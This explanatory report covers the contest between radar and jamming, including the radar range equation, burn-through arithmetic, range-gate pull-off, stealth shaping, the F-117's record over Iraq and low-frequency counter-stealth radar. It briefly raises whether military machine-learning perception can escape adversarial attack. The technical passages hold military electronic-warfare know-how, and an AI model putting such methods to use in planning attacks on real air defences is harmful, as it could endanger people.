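# Stealth, passive sensing and multistatic radar as ways out of the jamming contest, and whether military AI has an equivalent

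## The contest between radar and jamming, and what counts as leaving it

Radar detects distant objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the small part that bounces back. Jamming interferes with that detection, either by transmitting radio energy at the radar or by scattering reflectors that return false echoes. Airborne radars and jammers became practical during the Second World War, and from then on engineers on each side developed specific counters to the other's improvements, a pattern called a countermeasure cycle. In the 1970s the United States tried to escape the cycle by developing stealth, or low-observable, aircraft, which return very little echo. Sensors that do not transmit, and radars whose transmitters and receivers are far apart, changed the contest in other ways. Opponents now try to fool military systems that use machine learning to recognise objects, and it is an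 open question whether any comparable change could take those systems out of their own contest.

### How a radar measures range and bearing

An ordinary military radar is monostatic, meaning its transmitter and receiver are in the same place and usually share an antenna. The transmitter sends a short pulse and the receiver times the echo. Because the wave travels out and back at the speed of light, each microsecond of delay corresponds to about 150 metres of distance, so an echo that arrives after 200 microseconds means the target is 30 kilometres away. The antenna concentrates the pulse into a narrow beam, and the echo is strongest when the beam points straight at the target, so the antenna's direction at that moment gives the bearing. Many radars also measure the Doppler shift, the change in the echo's frequency caused by the target's motion, and calculate the closing speed from it.

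Air defences generally divide the work between two kinds of radar. Early-warning radars search a large volume of sky at long range but without much precision, while fire-control radars track a single target precisely enough to guide a missile. A measure that works against one kind may do little against the other.

The strength of a radar echo depends on the target's radar cross section (RCS), which is the size of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo. The usual reference is a smooth sphere about 1.1 metres across, with a frontal area of one square metre. RCS is a poor guide to physical size because it also depends on how much energy the surface reflects and how much of that energy the shape sends back towards the radar. A flat plate returns a very strong echo when it faces the radar squarely and almost none at other angles. Typical values are about 0.5 square metres for a missile,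 5 to 100 for a tactical jet and 10 to 1,000 for a bomber. These values also vary with the viewing angle. The same jet may have an RCS of 100 square metres from the side and little more than one from a rear quarter.

Engineers express numbers that span such a wide range in decibels (dB). A ratio in decibels is ten times its base-10 logarithm, so 10 dB is a factor of ten, 20 dB a factor of a hundred, and minus 30 dB a factor of a thousandth. RCS is measured in dBsm, or decibels relative to one square metre. A target with an RCS of 100 square metres is 20 dBsm, and one with an RCS of a thousandth of a square metre is minus 30 dBsm.

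### Noise, deception and chaff

A noise jammer transmits random energy on the radar's frequency to hide the echo. The jamming travels one way and weakens with the square of the distance, while the radar's signal travels out and back and weakens with the fourth power. At long range, a small jammer can therefore hide the echo of a much more powerful radar. As the aircraft approaches, the echo strengthens faster than the jamming, and inside the burn-through range the radar can detect it despite the noise. For example, if the jamming must be four times as strong as the echo to hide it, a 100-watt jammer with an antenna gain of 6 dB protects an aircraft with a radar cross-section of 18 square metres from a 100-kilowatt radar with an antenna gain of 42 dB down to a range of about 4.8 kilometres.

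A jammer is less effective when it has to spread its power over a wide band. If a 500-watt jammer spreads its noise evenly over 200 megahertz, only 7.5 watts falls within the 3 megahertz that a radar receiver listens to. If the jammer's crew know the radar's frequency, they can concentrate the power there (spot jamming), but a radar that hops between frequencies forces them to spread it again (barrage jamming) and waste most of it. The noise also reveals the jammer's position, and some missiles have a home-on-jam mode that steers towards it.

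Deceptive jamming uses forged echoes instead of noise. The standard example, range-gate pull-off, works against a radar that has locked on to a target and ignores everything outside a short window of range around it, called the range gate. The jammer copies the radar's pulse and sends the copy back at the same moment as the true echo. It then raises the copy's power until it is much stronger than the echo. The receiver lowers its sensitivity to avoid overload, and the true echo sinks into the background noise. Next, the jammer delays each copy slightly more than the last. The copy appears to recede, and the gate follows it until the aircraft is outside the gate. The jammer then switches off, which leaves the gate empty, and the radar must start searching again. Related techniques falsify speed or bearing.

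Chaff needs no transmitter. It consists of metallised strips that aircraft drop in clouds, each cut to a length that reflects the radar's frequency well. British bombers first used it in combat on 24 July 1943, over Hamburg. *What it Takes to Win*, a 2015 study by John Stillion and Bryan Clark for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, puts the number of false echoes at about 11,000, among some 740 real ones. Only 1.5 percent of the bombers failed to return, a loss rate three quarters lower than on earlier raids on the city. German controllers then gave up tracking single bombers and directed fighters into the bomber stream, whose position the chaff made obvious. The British advantage lasted a month. On 23 August they lost 56 of the 727 bombers they sent to Berlin, or 7.7 percent.

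### A chain of moves over North Vietnam

CSBA used declassified records to reconstruct a longer chain from Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968. North Vietnam's main surface-to-air missile was the Soviet SA-2. A ground radar tracked the aircraft, a radio beacon on the missile reported the missile's position, and a ground computer sent the missile steering commands. Before the Americans had effective countermeasures, about one missile in ten brought down an aircraft.

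In late 1966 American fighter-bombers began to carry jamming pods. Each pod produced about 400 watts of noise against a 600-kilowatt radar. One pod did little for a single aircraft, but the pods worked very well when four or more aircraft flew in a rigid, carefully spaced formation. This formation was vulnerable to fighters, and North Vietnamese pilots shot down nine American aircraft in April 1967, though by June their own losses had forced them to slow down. From July the missile crews tracked targets by hand instead of automatically and used a home-on-jam mode. Monthly American losses to missiles rose from two in June to eleven in November. A new pod then jammed the missiles' beacon instead of the tracking radar, so the ground computer sent faulty commands and missiles usually crashed within seconds. Losses fell to two in December. In 1968 Soviet engineers recovered pods from lost aircraft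 and moved the beacon to other frequencies, and by 1972 beacon jamming no longer worked.

Each of these replies was a narrow change to a formation, a tracking procedure or a frequency. Throughout, a powerful ground radar kept transmitting, and the aircraft it illuminated kept jamming it.

### Three phases, and the case that the second had run out

*Winning the Airwaves* (Clark and Gunzinger, 2017), a revised edition of a 2015 CSBA study, treats the contest between radar and jamming as the second of three phases. In the first, which began with radio in the First World War, forces transmitted and their opponents mostly listened. Direction-finding receivers located ships and headquarters by their signals, and jamming was rare because early radios could not jam a frequency and use it at the same time. The second phase began in the Second World War, when radars and jammers became small enough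 for aircraft. Listening alone had also become too slow, since a bomber could reach its target before anyone acted on a bearing. Both sides now transmitted and kept adding power and frequencies. In the third phase, which began late in the Cold War, the contest is between stealth and networks that transmit little or nothing.

Clark and Gunzinger argue that improvements within a phase usually bring temporary gains, while the side that reaches the next phase first gains a more durable advantage. According to CSBA's earlier study, the exchange of moves speeds up until one side cannot keep pace or one side changes the contest by removing the physical effect on which the other's detection depends. In the early years of the Second World War, the first countermeasure to a new electronic system took almost three months to appear; by the start of 1944, it took about 45 days.

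There are two kinds of evidence that the second phase had become unsustainable. The first is the share of effort that went into protection. By 1944 Britain was diverting about 20 percent of its bomber fleet to electronic support. Across all of Rolling Thunder, slightly more than a third of American sorties were not strikes. Towards the end of the Vietnam War, half to three quarters of the aircraft in a strike package were there to suppress the defences, according to Clark and Gunzinger. Analysts call this virtual attrition, because aircraft assigned to escort or jamming, like those that have crashed, drop no bombs. CSBA estimates that virtual attrition during Rolling Thunder kept American aircraft from dropping 126,000 tons of bombs, compared with the 700,000 tons they did drop.

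The other kind is losses. Clark and Gunzinger report that even with all that support, losses reached 2 percent per strike package in the American bombing of 1972 (they call it Rolling Thunder II, but the operation was Linebacker II) and in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. If a force loses a fraction *p* of its aircraft on every mission and receives no replacements, the fraction left after *n* missions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2 percent per mission, roughly a quarter of the force is gone after fifteen missions. At the Rolling Thunder average of 0.27 percent, 96 percent would remain. Over a typical US Air Force tour of a hundred missions over North Vietnam, an airman would have had about a 76 percent chance of never losing an aircraft at the lower rate and 13 percent at the higher.

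The 2 percent figure, however, is a peak from two short periods of fighting. In the eleven days of Linebacker II, the United States lost 15 B-52 bombers to North Vietnamese missiles in almost 750 missions. Israel lost about 50 aircraft in about 2,600 sorties over the first four days of the 1973 war. Its loss rate then fell to about 0.3 percent, once Egypt and Syria had fired most of their missiles and Israeli attacks had reduced the rest. These losses are evidence that an air force could no longer count on surviving the opening of a war against a well-stocked modern defence, but not that jamming and suppression had stopped working altogether.

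The phase scheme also warrants some caution. Clark and Gunzinger took their history from the Stillion and Clark study, so the two are one account. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Studying Battle Networks*, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had sponsored the first stealth demonstrator, requested and paid for that study. This doesn't affect the sortie and loss counts, but it is a reason to look hard at the step from "very costly" to "time to leave".

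Clark's own work includes a counterexample, in which the Allies defeated German submarines and air defences largely by adapting faster within the second phase. *Regaining EMS Superiority Through New Technologies* (Clark, 2021), his written testimony to a House subcommittee, credits those victories partly to this faster adaptation (EMS is the electromagnetic spectrum). He doubts that the United States could win that way again, because fitting a new countermeasure to a modern, tightly integrated ship or aircraft can take years, and he expects that answering each threat in turn would be unaffordable and always late. On that view, the case for leaving a cycle depends on how quickly a side can adapt within it, which differs between militaries.

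### Four tests for an exit

An exit from the contest is a change that makes the opponent's existing counters lose most of their value and forces a slower or more expensive kind of response. Almost any successful new device looks like an exit in its first month, as chaff did at Hamburg. Four tests help distinguish real exits from devices that only look like them at first.

1. **Do the opponent's existing counters lose value?** What matters is the equipment and training already in service. If most of it still works after some adjustment, the change is an ordinary move in the cycle.
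2. **Must the opponent change architecture instead of settings?** A new frequency, waveform or operating drill is a setting. A different type of sensor, a different layout of sites or a new network to connect them is architecture.
3. **Does the reply cost more than the move?** The comparison has to use the cheapest adequate reply. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* (1999) points out that if a target's RCS falls a thousandfold, a monostatic radar needs a thousand times the power to detect it at the same range. That is a ruinous exchange for the defender, unless some other sensor does the job for less.
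4. **How long does the advantage last?** The clock runs from first use in combat to the first reply that restores a useful part of what the opponent lost.

The beacon-jamming pod of late 1967 does very well on the first test, since it all but disabled the SA-2, but it fails the second because new beacon frequencies were enough to defeat it. How long it worked is hard to interpret, because President Johnson halted most of the bombing in March 1968 and the defenders then had little occasion to respond.

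The British bombing radar H2S is harder to classify. It used the cavity magnetron, a device that generated high power at frequencies where German industry could not, so German forces had no means of jamming it. They captured a set within days of its first use in early 1943 but still needed 25 months to field their own radar in the same band. CSBA calls this the great exception to the war's shrinking response times. But a receiver is much easier to build than a transmitter, and by September 1943 German units had receivers that guided night fighters to the aircraft carrying H2S. The advantage therefore lasted about seven months if measured to the first useful reply, rather than the 25 it took to field an equal radar. The shorter period is the one that mattered to the crews, which is why the first useful reply is the one to time.

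The same tests can be applied to learned perception, in which a model recognises objects by training on data, such as labelled pictures of vehicles, instead of following rules written by engineers. An adversarial example is an input or physical object designed to make such a model give a wrong answer, for instance a patterned panel on a vehicle's roof. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the standard vocabulary. It classes such attacks as "evasion" and states that machine-learning systems remain vulnerable despite their progress. Designers of military systems have three main candidates for a way out: combining several sensors into one judgment (sensor fusion), keeping a human in the decision, and adding components that do not learn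 from data. Each may make an attack harder, but it counts as a way out only if it also makes attackers' existing methods less useful, and continues to do so once they know about it.

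## How low-observable design changes detection and jamming

Stealth designers try to reduce one quantity, the target's radar cross-section (RCS). A smaller RCS shortens the range at which a radar can detect an aircraft. It shortens the burn-through range, inside which the echo overcomes jamming, by a much larger factor. Both results follow from calculating how the radar's power weakens on its way to the target and back.

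### The fourth-root law

A teaching text, the U.S. Air Force Academy's *The Radar Range Equation*, does the tracing in three steps. A transmitter of power *P* feeds an antenna of gain *G*, the factor by which the antenna concentrates power compared with spreading it equally in all directions. By the time the pulse reaches range *R*, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*R*², so each square metre at the target receives *PG*/(4π*R*²) watts. The target scatters this power as an ideal reflector of area σ would, where σ is its RCS, and the echo spreads over a second sphere on the way back. The antenna then gathers the echo over an effective area of *G*λ²/(4π), where λ is the wavelength. Multiplying these together gives the echo power *S* in a monostatic radar that uses one antenna for both jobs:

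*S* = *P G*² λ² σ / ((4π)³ *R*⁴)

A radar detects the target when *S* is at least as large as *S*min, the weakest echo that the receiver can distinguish from noise. Setting the two equal and solving for range gives the maximum detection range:

*R*max = [*P G*² λ² σ / ((4π)³ *S*min)]^(1/4)

A radar's detection range is proportional to the fourth root of both the target's radar cross-section (RCS) and the transmitter's power. Doubling the power therefore adds only 19 percent to the range, and it takes sixteen times the power to detect the same target twice as far away.

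The Academy's example is a one-megawatt radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres and an antenna gain of 30 dB, which can detect a target of 1 square metre at 472 kilometres. The echo at that distance is about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. If the target's RCS falls to 0.001 square metres, or minus 30 dBsm, the range shrinks by the fourth root of a thousand, about 5.6, to 84 kilometres. (The larger figure is a little theoretical. Because the Earth curves, a ground radar has a line of sight to 472 kilometres only if the target flies above about 13 kilometres.)

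Shrinking a target's radar echo a thousandfold cuts detection range by a factor of less than six. The defender faces a far worse tradeoff, since recovering the lost range through power alone would take a one-gigawatt transmitter.

### Gaps and minutes

Suppose a defender has placed such radars in a line, 400 kilometres apart. Their coverage overlaps heavily against the 1-square-metre target. Against the stealthy one, each radar covers a circle with a radius of 84 kilometres, which leaves gaps of 232 kilometres between neighbouring circles. A line without gaps would take 5.6 times the minimum number of radars needed against the 1-square-metre target. Covering a whole territory would take about 32 times as many, because the area each radar covers shrinks with the square of its range.

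The defender also loses time. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second takes 31 minutes to cover 472 kilometres and less than six minutes to cover 84. In those six minutes the defender has to notice the target, report it to a missile battery, lock on with a fire-control radar and get a missile out to it. If the aircraft's track passes 80 kilometres to one side of the radar, the radar can follow the ordinary target for about an hour but the stealthy one for only three and a half minutes. Pilots who know where the radars are can therefore plan routes between them that would not work for a conventional aircraft.

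All this assumes a single RCS of 0.001 square metres, but a real aircraft's RCS changes with the radar's direction and frequency.

### Shape, edges and absorbers

A flat metal plate illustrates how strongly shape affects RCS. When a square plate, one metre on a side, directly faces a radar with a 10-centimetre wavelength, physical optics, the standard approximation, gives it an RCS of 4π*A*²/λ², where *A* is the plate's area and λ is the wavelength, or about 1,260 square metres. Tilting the plate back by 30 degrees sends most of the reflection away from the radar, and the highest RCS near that angle is about 1 square metre. Turning the tilted plate so that a corner points at the radar instead of an edge reduces this to about 0.004 square metres. A straight edge scatters strongly at right angles to its length, so a designer must sweep the edges away from likely radar positions as well as tilt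 the surfaces.

Every aircraft still has wing edges, doors and panel joints. Designers align them in a few shared directions so that their reflections merge into a few narrow spikes instead of many scattered ones. A radar in the path of a spike may briefly get a strong echo, but the spike sweeps past as the aircraft moves, often before the radar can establish a track. For this reason, each segment of the B-2 bomber's sawtooth trailing edge is parallel to one of the leading edges.

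Cavities and corners need separate treatment. Two surfaces that meet at a right angle return a wave to its source over a wide range of directions, so stealthy aircraft have slanted tail fins or none. Radar waves that enter an engine inlet reach the compressor blades and come back out, so designers cover the inlet with a fine grid or hide the engine behind a curved, absorbent duct. An uncoated canopy lets waves into a cockpit full of corners, so designers add a thin conductive coating that makes the waves glance off the outside. Stealthy aircraft also carry bombs and missiles inside the fuselage to hide them from radar.

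Absorbent materials turn part of the incoming radar energy into heat. RF Essentials' *Stealth Technology and Radar Cross Section Reduction*, a supplier's guide, puts the usual reduction in reflected energy at 10 to 20 dB at the frequency for which the material was designed. Even a 20 dB reduction would leave the aircraft detectable at about a third of the original distance, so shaping has to come first, with absorbers reducing the reflection further. The simplest absorbers also need to be about a quarter of a wavelength thick, which is less than a centimetre against a typical fire-control radar but half a metre against an early-warning radar at 150 megahertz.

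Shaping is also less effective at long wavelengths. At a wavelength of one metre, the tilted, corner-on plate has a radar cross-section of roughly 0.4 square metres, a hundred times its value at 10 centimetres, because waves as long as the plate spread out from it instead of bouncing off in a tight beam. Clark and Gunzinger describe the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, as a compromise. Its designers minimised the echo from the nose and tail at the frequencies of the fire-control radars of the day, and accepted much larger echoes from the side and at other frequencies, including those of long-range early-warning radars.

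Rebecca Grant, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine, used three notional shapes to show how RCS varies with angle. A "Fuzzball" has the same RCS from every direction. A "Pacman" has a reduced RCS only from the front, which is what a retrofit to a conventional aircraft can achieve. A "Bowtie" has a low RCS all round that is lowest from the front and rear, and she puts the F-117 and B-2 in this group. She then simulated attacks on a capital city ringed with modern missiles and counted the minutes in which a battery could have taken a valid shot. At 500 feet, the conventional aircraft was exposed to such a shot for 23 minutes and the Bowtie for seven. At 25,000 feet, the figures were 29 and eight. The Pacman did little better than the conventional aircraft, because it exposed its untreated sides and tail to the defenders when it turned for home. The model is deliberately simple, and Grant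 didn't estimate how many aircraft would have been shot down. Its most useful result is that reducing RCS from only one direction helps very little against overlapping missile sites.

### Edge currents, Echo 1 and Have Blue

Designers had to predict an aircraft's echo before they could shape the aircraft to reduce it, but physical optics, one way of predicting the echo, was least reliable where they needed it most. A radar wave makes electric currents flow in a metal surface, and those currents radiate the echo. Physical optics assumes that the current at each lit point is the same as on an infinite flat sheet touching the surface there, and that no current flows in the shadow. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, called this the uniform part of the current and showed that edges, bends and points add a nonuniform part, which is strong only within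 about a wavelength of the edge. He had no simple formula for the nonuniform current, so he calculated the field it radiates by treating each short stretch of edge as part of an infinite wedge, which has an exact solution, and then allowed for waves that travel from one edge and scatter again at the next.

On an ordinary aircraft, the nonuniform part is a small correction to large mirror-like reflections. Once a designer has angled the surfaces to send those reflections away from the radar, the edges produce much of the remaining echo. L. A. Vaynshteyn already noted in the foreword to the book that edge currents contribute most of the scattered field in some cases.

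Ufimtsev worked at a Soviet military radar institute and published openly, and the US Air Force had his book translated in 1971. Accounts differ on who gained most from it. IEEE's summary, *Physical theory of diffraction*, credits the theory with a central role at Lockheed. The historian Peter Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, writes that both American design teams used it, especially Northrop's. He also treats it as one of several contributions. The Air Force had funded research on radar scattering since the 1950s, and computers had become powerful enough to add up the echoes from a whole aircraft.

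By Westwick's account, DARPA and the Air Force set out in 1974 to cut the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an aircraft by a factor of ten. Under the fourth-root law, that required a ten-thousandfold cut in RCS. According to DARPA's *Stealth*, the agency asked five companies what RCS an aircraft would need and whether they could build one. McDonnell Douglas was the first to work out suitable thresholds but could not design an aircraft to meet them. DARPA had not invited Lockheed, because it didn't know about the company's secret work on low-signature spy planes, but later let Lockheed join under a one-dollar contract.

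Lockheed designed its aircraft with a computer program, Echo 1, which predicted radar returns but could calculate in only two dimensions, so the engineers built the aircraft out of flat facets. It flew badly, as stealthy shapes tend to, and depended on flight computers that could correct its motion faster than a pilot. Lockheed had put its radar specialists in charge of the shape, while Northrop gave its aerodynamicists more say and produced a compromise. Northrop lost the contest after both companies tested models on a radar range. Lockheed's demonstrator, Have Blue, flew by the end of 1977, 20 months after the contract, and its successor, the F-117, entered service in October 1983.

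Northrop preferred curves, and its battlefield surveillance demonstrator, Tacit Blue, was the first aircraft to achieve a low RCS with curved surfaces, which also reduced drag. Northrop won the B-2 contract in 1981, and the bomber needed that efficiency to fly intercontinental distances. The B-2 is a tailless flying wing. Its designers reduced its echo from all directions, whereas the F-117's designers reduced it mainly from the nose and tail.

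### Why stealth makes jamming more valuable

The radar equation also explains what stealth does to jamming. Consider a self-protection jammer, which the target itself carries, with power *P*j and antenna gain *G*j. Its signal makes only a one-way trip, so the radar receives

*J* = *P*j *G*j *G* λ² / ((4π)² *R*²)

Dividing this by the echo power *S* gives the ratio in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Jammer / J/S Explorer*:

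*J*/*S* = 4π *P*j *G*j *R*² / (*P G* σ)

The ratio grows with the square of the range. If the radar can still pick out the echo when the jamming is *k* times as strong, burn-through happens at

*R*bt = √[*k P G* σ / (4π *P*j *G*j)]

Burn-through range therefore varies with the square root of RCS, whereas detection range without jamming varies with the fourth root. Cutting RCS a thousandfold makes the burn-through range about 32 times shorter, or lets the aircraft keep the same burn-through range with a thousandth of the jammer power. In the earlier example, a 100-watt jammer protected an aircraft with an RCS of 18 square metres, and the 100-kilowatt radar burned through at 4.8 kilometres. With an RCS of 0.018 square metres, the radar would burn through at about 150 metres, or the aircraft could keep the burn-through range at 4.8 kilometres with a 0.1-watt jammer.

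| Cut in RCS | Detection range that remains, no jamming | Burn-through range that remains, jammer on the target | Jammer power needed for the original burn-through range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB (10 times) | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 20 dB (100 times) | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 30 dB (1,000 times) | 18% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 40 dB (10,000 times) | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |

The square-root rule applies only when the jammer travels with the target. A stand-off jammer, on a separate aircraft that stays outside missile range, delivers roughly constant noise while the strike aircraft approaches. Only the echo changes with the strike aircraft's range, so burn-through range varies with the fourth root of RCS. In both cases, reducing the echo to a thousandth reduces the jamming power needed to hide it by the same factor.

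A weaker echo also helps deceptive jamming, because the jamming stays much stronger than the echo for longer as the aircraft closes in. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack* notes that a modern radar can keep a usable track when the jamming is about ten times as strong as the echo, and that techniques such as range-gate pull-off need a higher ratio and are the first to fail as an aircraft approaches.

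Jamming is still useful to a stealthy aircraft, and each watt of it is more effective than it would be for a conventional aircraft. The conventional aircraft needs a powerful jammer, which is easy to locate. Clark and Gunzinger consider it a major lesson of the F-117 that a stealthy aircraft can use weaker jammers, which are less likely to give it away.

### The aircraft's own transmissions

A low RCS does little to hide an aircraft that is transmitting. The square law that favours a jammer also favours anyone listening for a radar. Suppose an aircraft's radar, with an antenna gain of 1,000, illuminates a target of 10 square metres at 50 kilometres. A plain antenna on that target receives about three million times as much power as the echo brings back to the radar. A defender with a suitable receiver could therefore detect the radar long before its operator detected anything.

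The radar has one advantage over the listener, because its receiver can be matched to the exact signal it transmits. Low-probability-of-intercept designs use this advantage by spreading the radar's energy over a long pulse and a wide band of frequencies. Little energy is then detectable at any instant on any one frequency, but the radar's own receiver can add the pieces back together. The radar also uses no more power than the task needs, keeps its beam narrow and transmits rarely. Clark and Gunzinger distinguish low probability of detection, where power and beam control keep a signal from reaching anyone but its intended receiver, from low probability of intercept, where an opponent may receive the signal but cannot recognise or analyse it. The same methods apply to radio links between aircraft.

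DARPA made such radars part of the stealth programme from the start. Tacit Blue was meant to operate a surveillance radar while keeping a low RCS, and Northrop designed the airframe around the radar. F-117 pilots took the simpler course of flying to the target at night without using radar or radio, on routes that a planning computer had worked out around the known defences.

### The F-117 over Iraq

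The F-117's main test came in the 43-day air campaign against Iraq in January and February 1991. The fullest outside review is *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress. It counts 1,299 F-117 sorties (Grant has 1,297) and 1,788 strikes, with no F-117 lost or damaged. Iraqi fire brought down 38 aircraft across the coalition and damaged 48.

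GAO did not accept that this record proved the value of stealth. It calculated that a conventional aircraft flying as many strikes would most likely have taken no hits either, given an average of 1.7 aircraft lost or damaged per 1,000 strikes. The rate does not support that conclusion, because an aircraft type that flies 1,788 strikes at 1.7 per 1,000 should expect about three hits and has about a 5 percent chance of taking none. GAO's argument is stronger if only losses are counted. The seven other American types in its comparison lost 16 aircraft in about 34,100 strikes, and at that rate the chance of no losses in 1,788 strikes is about 43 percent.

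GAO's better argument was that F-117s attacked only at night and from medium altitude, conditions in which every type of aircraft was safer. F-16s and A-10s each flew at least as many night strikes, and GAO's records show none lost or damaged at night, although about a quarter of all casualties have no recorded time of day. Guns and heat-seeking missiles were the main danger, causing 61 of the 86 casualties. Radar-guided missiles, the weapons that stealth is meant to defeat, caused 14. Nine of those came in the first five days, before attacks on the radar sites and the crews' fear of switching on their radars had made the missiles largely ineffective.

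The Pentagon replied that F-117s went where the defences were strongest. According to The Spokesman-Review, Frederick Frostic, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, called GAO's analysis simplistic for leaving this out. GAO had a partial answer, which was that Baghdad's 58 missile batteries stood all around the metropolitan area and five other types of aircraft repeatedly attacked targets there. But GAO also reports that commanders stopped sending large F-16 formations to the centre of the city after radar-guided missiles shot down two F-16s in the first week, while F-117s kept going there. Daylight doesn't explain those two losses, because radar works equally well at night. This evidence is limited, but it bears more directly on stealth than the overall loss rates do.

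The claim about support aircraft mattered most for escaping the jamming contest, because escorts and jammers had made up so much of earlier strike forces. Air Force generals told Congress that eight F-117s with two tankers could do the work of 16 conventional bombers with laser-guided bombs and 39 supporting aircraft, or of 32 bombers with unguided bombs and 43 supporting aircraft. GAO traced the comparison to two raids on the Baghdad nuclear research site early in the war. One was a failed daylight attack on the third day by 56 F-16s with unguided bombs. Commanders had cut the conventional packages substantially by the end of the first week, so the contrast was not typical. The F-117s also had more help than the generals described. After press reports in late 1991, the Air Force agreed that EF-111 jamming aircraft had sometimes supported them from a distance. Grant maintains that they had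 no such help on the first night but that crews welcomed it later, with good reason given the burn-through arithmetic.

GAO also disputed the Defense Department's report that 80 percent of the F-117's bombs hit their targets. It found that about a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other records, and that a scheduled mission had only a 75 percent chance of releasing its bombs. It estimated that a planned strike had a 41 to 60 percent chance of hitting its target, which it still considered highly effective. The F-117s missed 40 percent of their air defence targets on the first night, when, according to Lockheed, the Iraqi air defence system collapsed. These figures help in judging the F-117 as a bomber but have little to do with whether radars could detect it.

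The public record does not show how often Iraqi radars detected F-117s. GAO asked for that classified information, and officials refused. The Air Force said that stealth had given it surprise every night, but GAO found that gunners sometimes opened fire before the first bombs fell, and that pilots of several types of conventional aircraft had also met no gunfire until their bombs exploded. *GAO Launches a Dud*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attacked GAO's report for leaving the impression that stealth and guided weapons had performed no better than older systems. That impression is too strong, but the F-117's perfect record in 1,299 sorties did not settle the matter.

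### Old counters and new architecture

The first of the four tests for an exit is whether the opponent's existing counters lose most of their value. Stealth passes it only against radar-guided missiles, but that class of weapon had driven the whole jamming contest. Over the previous three decades, air defenders had answered jamming with more power, faster changes of frequency and missiles that home on the jammer. More power helps little against a stealth aircraft, because detection range grows only with the fourth root of power. Changing frequency does not strengthen a weak echo, and a home-on-jam missile needs an aircraft that is jamming. The equations are better evidence for this than the 1991 war, in which the coalition suppressed most of the Iraqi radars within a week by other means. A low RCS gave no protection against heat-seeking missiles or guns aimed by eye, which F-117s avoided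 by flying high and at night.

The second test is whether the defender must change architecture instead of settings. A monostatic fire-control radar can't recover a thousandfold loss by changing its settings. Listening longer in each direction, for example, would turn a ten-second sweep of the sky into one of nearly three hours. The defender might instead use a radar at a much longer wavelength, a denser network of sites, receivers placed far from the transmitter, or a sensor that doesn't depend on a radar echo, and each of these is a change of architecture. Stealth passes this test with one reservation, which is that many air defences already had long-wavelength early-warning radars. A Serbian missile unit that used one shot down an F-117 in 1999.

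## How defenders answered stealth with low-frequency radar, and what the advantage cost

In 1999 a Serbian missile unit found the F-117 with the help of a P-18, a Soviet early-warning radar that entered service in the 1970s and worked at a wavelength of about two metres. The P-18 was not designed to detect stealth aircraft, but it could do so at short range because shaping and thin absorbers, the two main ways of reducing an aircraft's radar cross section (RCS), both work less well as the wavelength grows. But long wavelengths also make a radar imprecise, and much of the argument about stealth since 1999 has been about how far defenders can overcome that.

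### What long waves do to a stealthy shape

Tilting a flat panel hides it from radar only if the panel reflects a narrow beam. The beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the panel's length. A two-metre panel reflects the 3-centimetre waves of a fire-control radar in a beam less than one degree wide. At a wavelength of two metres, the beam is about 57 degrees wide, and some of it reaches the radar at almost any tilt. For this reason, *Detection Of Stealth Vehicles Using Vhf Radar* (Dolgin, 2016), a patent application from the American company Raytheon, proposes using very high frequency (VHF) waves, which are 1 to 10 metres long, or ultra high frequency (UHF) waves, which are 10 centimetres to 1 metre long. Despite their names, both bands are low in frequency by radar standards.

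A second effect, resonance, appears when the wavelength is close to the size of a part of the aircraft, such as a fin or wingtip. Some of the wave bounces straight back while some creeps around the far side before returning, and the two reinforce or cancel each other depending on the frequency. A radar that uses only one frequency may therefore get only a weak echo. WarfareSims, a wargaming website, gives the example of the E-2 Hawkeye, an American early-warning aircraft whose radar waves are about 75 centimetres long, so parts as large as a fin tip can resonate. *Resonance-region target detection with wideband VHF radar* (You, Wan and colleagues, 2013) studied models of a Boeing 747 and a Predator drone at 40 to 80 megahertz and described a wideband radar that compensates for these changes in echo strength. Neither aircraft is stealthy, so the paper supports the method but gives no detection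 range for an F-117 or a B-2.

Absorbers are little help either, since a simple one would have to be about half a metre thick to work against a P-18. WarfareSims points out that even if an aircraft could carry that much material, mechanics would have to dig through it to reach an engine or electronics.

### Detecting, tracking and guiding

The long wavelengths that weaken shaping also blur the radar's picture. The width of a radar's beam, in radians, is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. At a wavelength of two metres, a ten-metre antenna produces a beam 0.2 radians wide, or about 11 degrees, which is 20 kilometres across at a range of 100 kilometres. A fire-control radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength and a 1.5-metre antenna has a beam only 2 kilometres across at the same range. To match it at a wavelength of two metres, the antenna would have to be 100 metres wide.

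Range is less of a problem because the radar measures it by timing the echo. A signal with a bandwidth of 1 megahertz can separate targets 150 metres apart at any wavelength. The metre-wave radar therefore places an aircraft on an arc 150 metres deep and 20 kilometres long. A good operator can narrow this down by taking the midpoint between where the echo rises and where it fades. With a strong echo, the error may fall to a tenth of the beamwidth, or 2 kilometres, but a missile's warhead has to explode within a few tens of metres of its target.

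Detecting an aircraft is much easier than shooting it down. Detection only establishes that something is there. Tracking joins repeated measurements into a path that predicts where the aircraft will be next. Guiding a missile requires knowing the aircraft's position precisely and almost continuously until the missile arrives. *The Need for SEAD Part II* (Pietrucha, 2016) reports that when the United States decided to produce the F-117 in 1978, the Soviet Union had four VHF surveillance radars in service, none of which could measure height. (SEAD is the suppression of enemy air defences, by jamming or by attacking radars.) An operator who noticed a faint echo could not have told a missile battery the aircraft's altitude.

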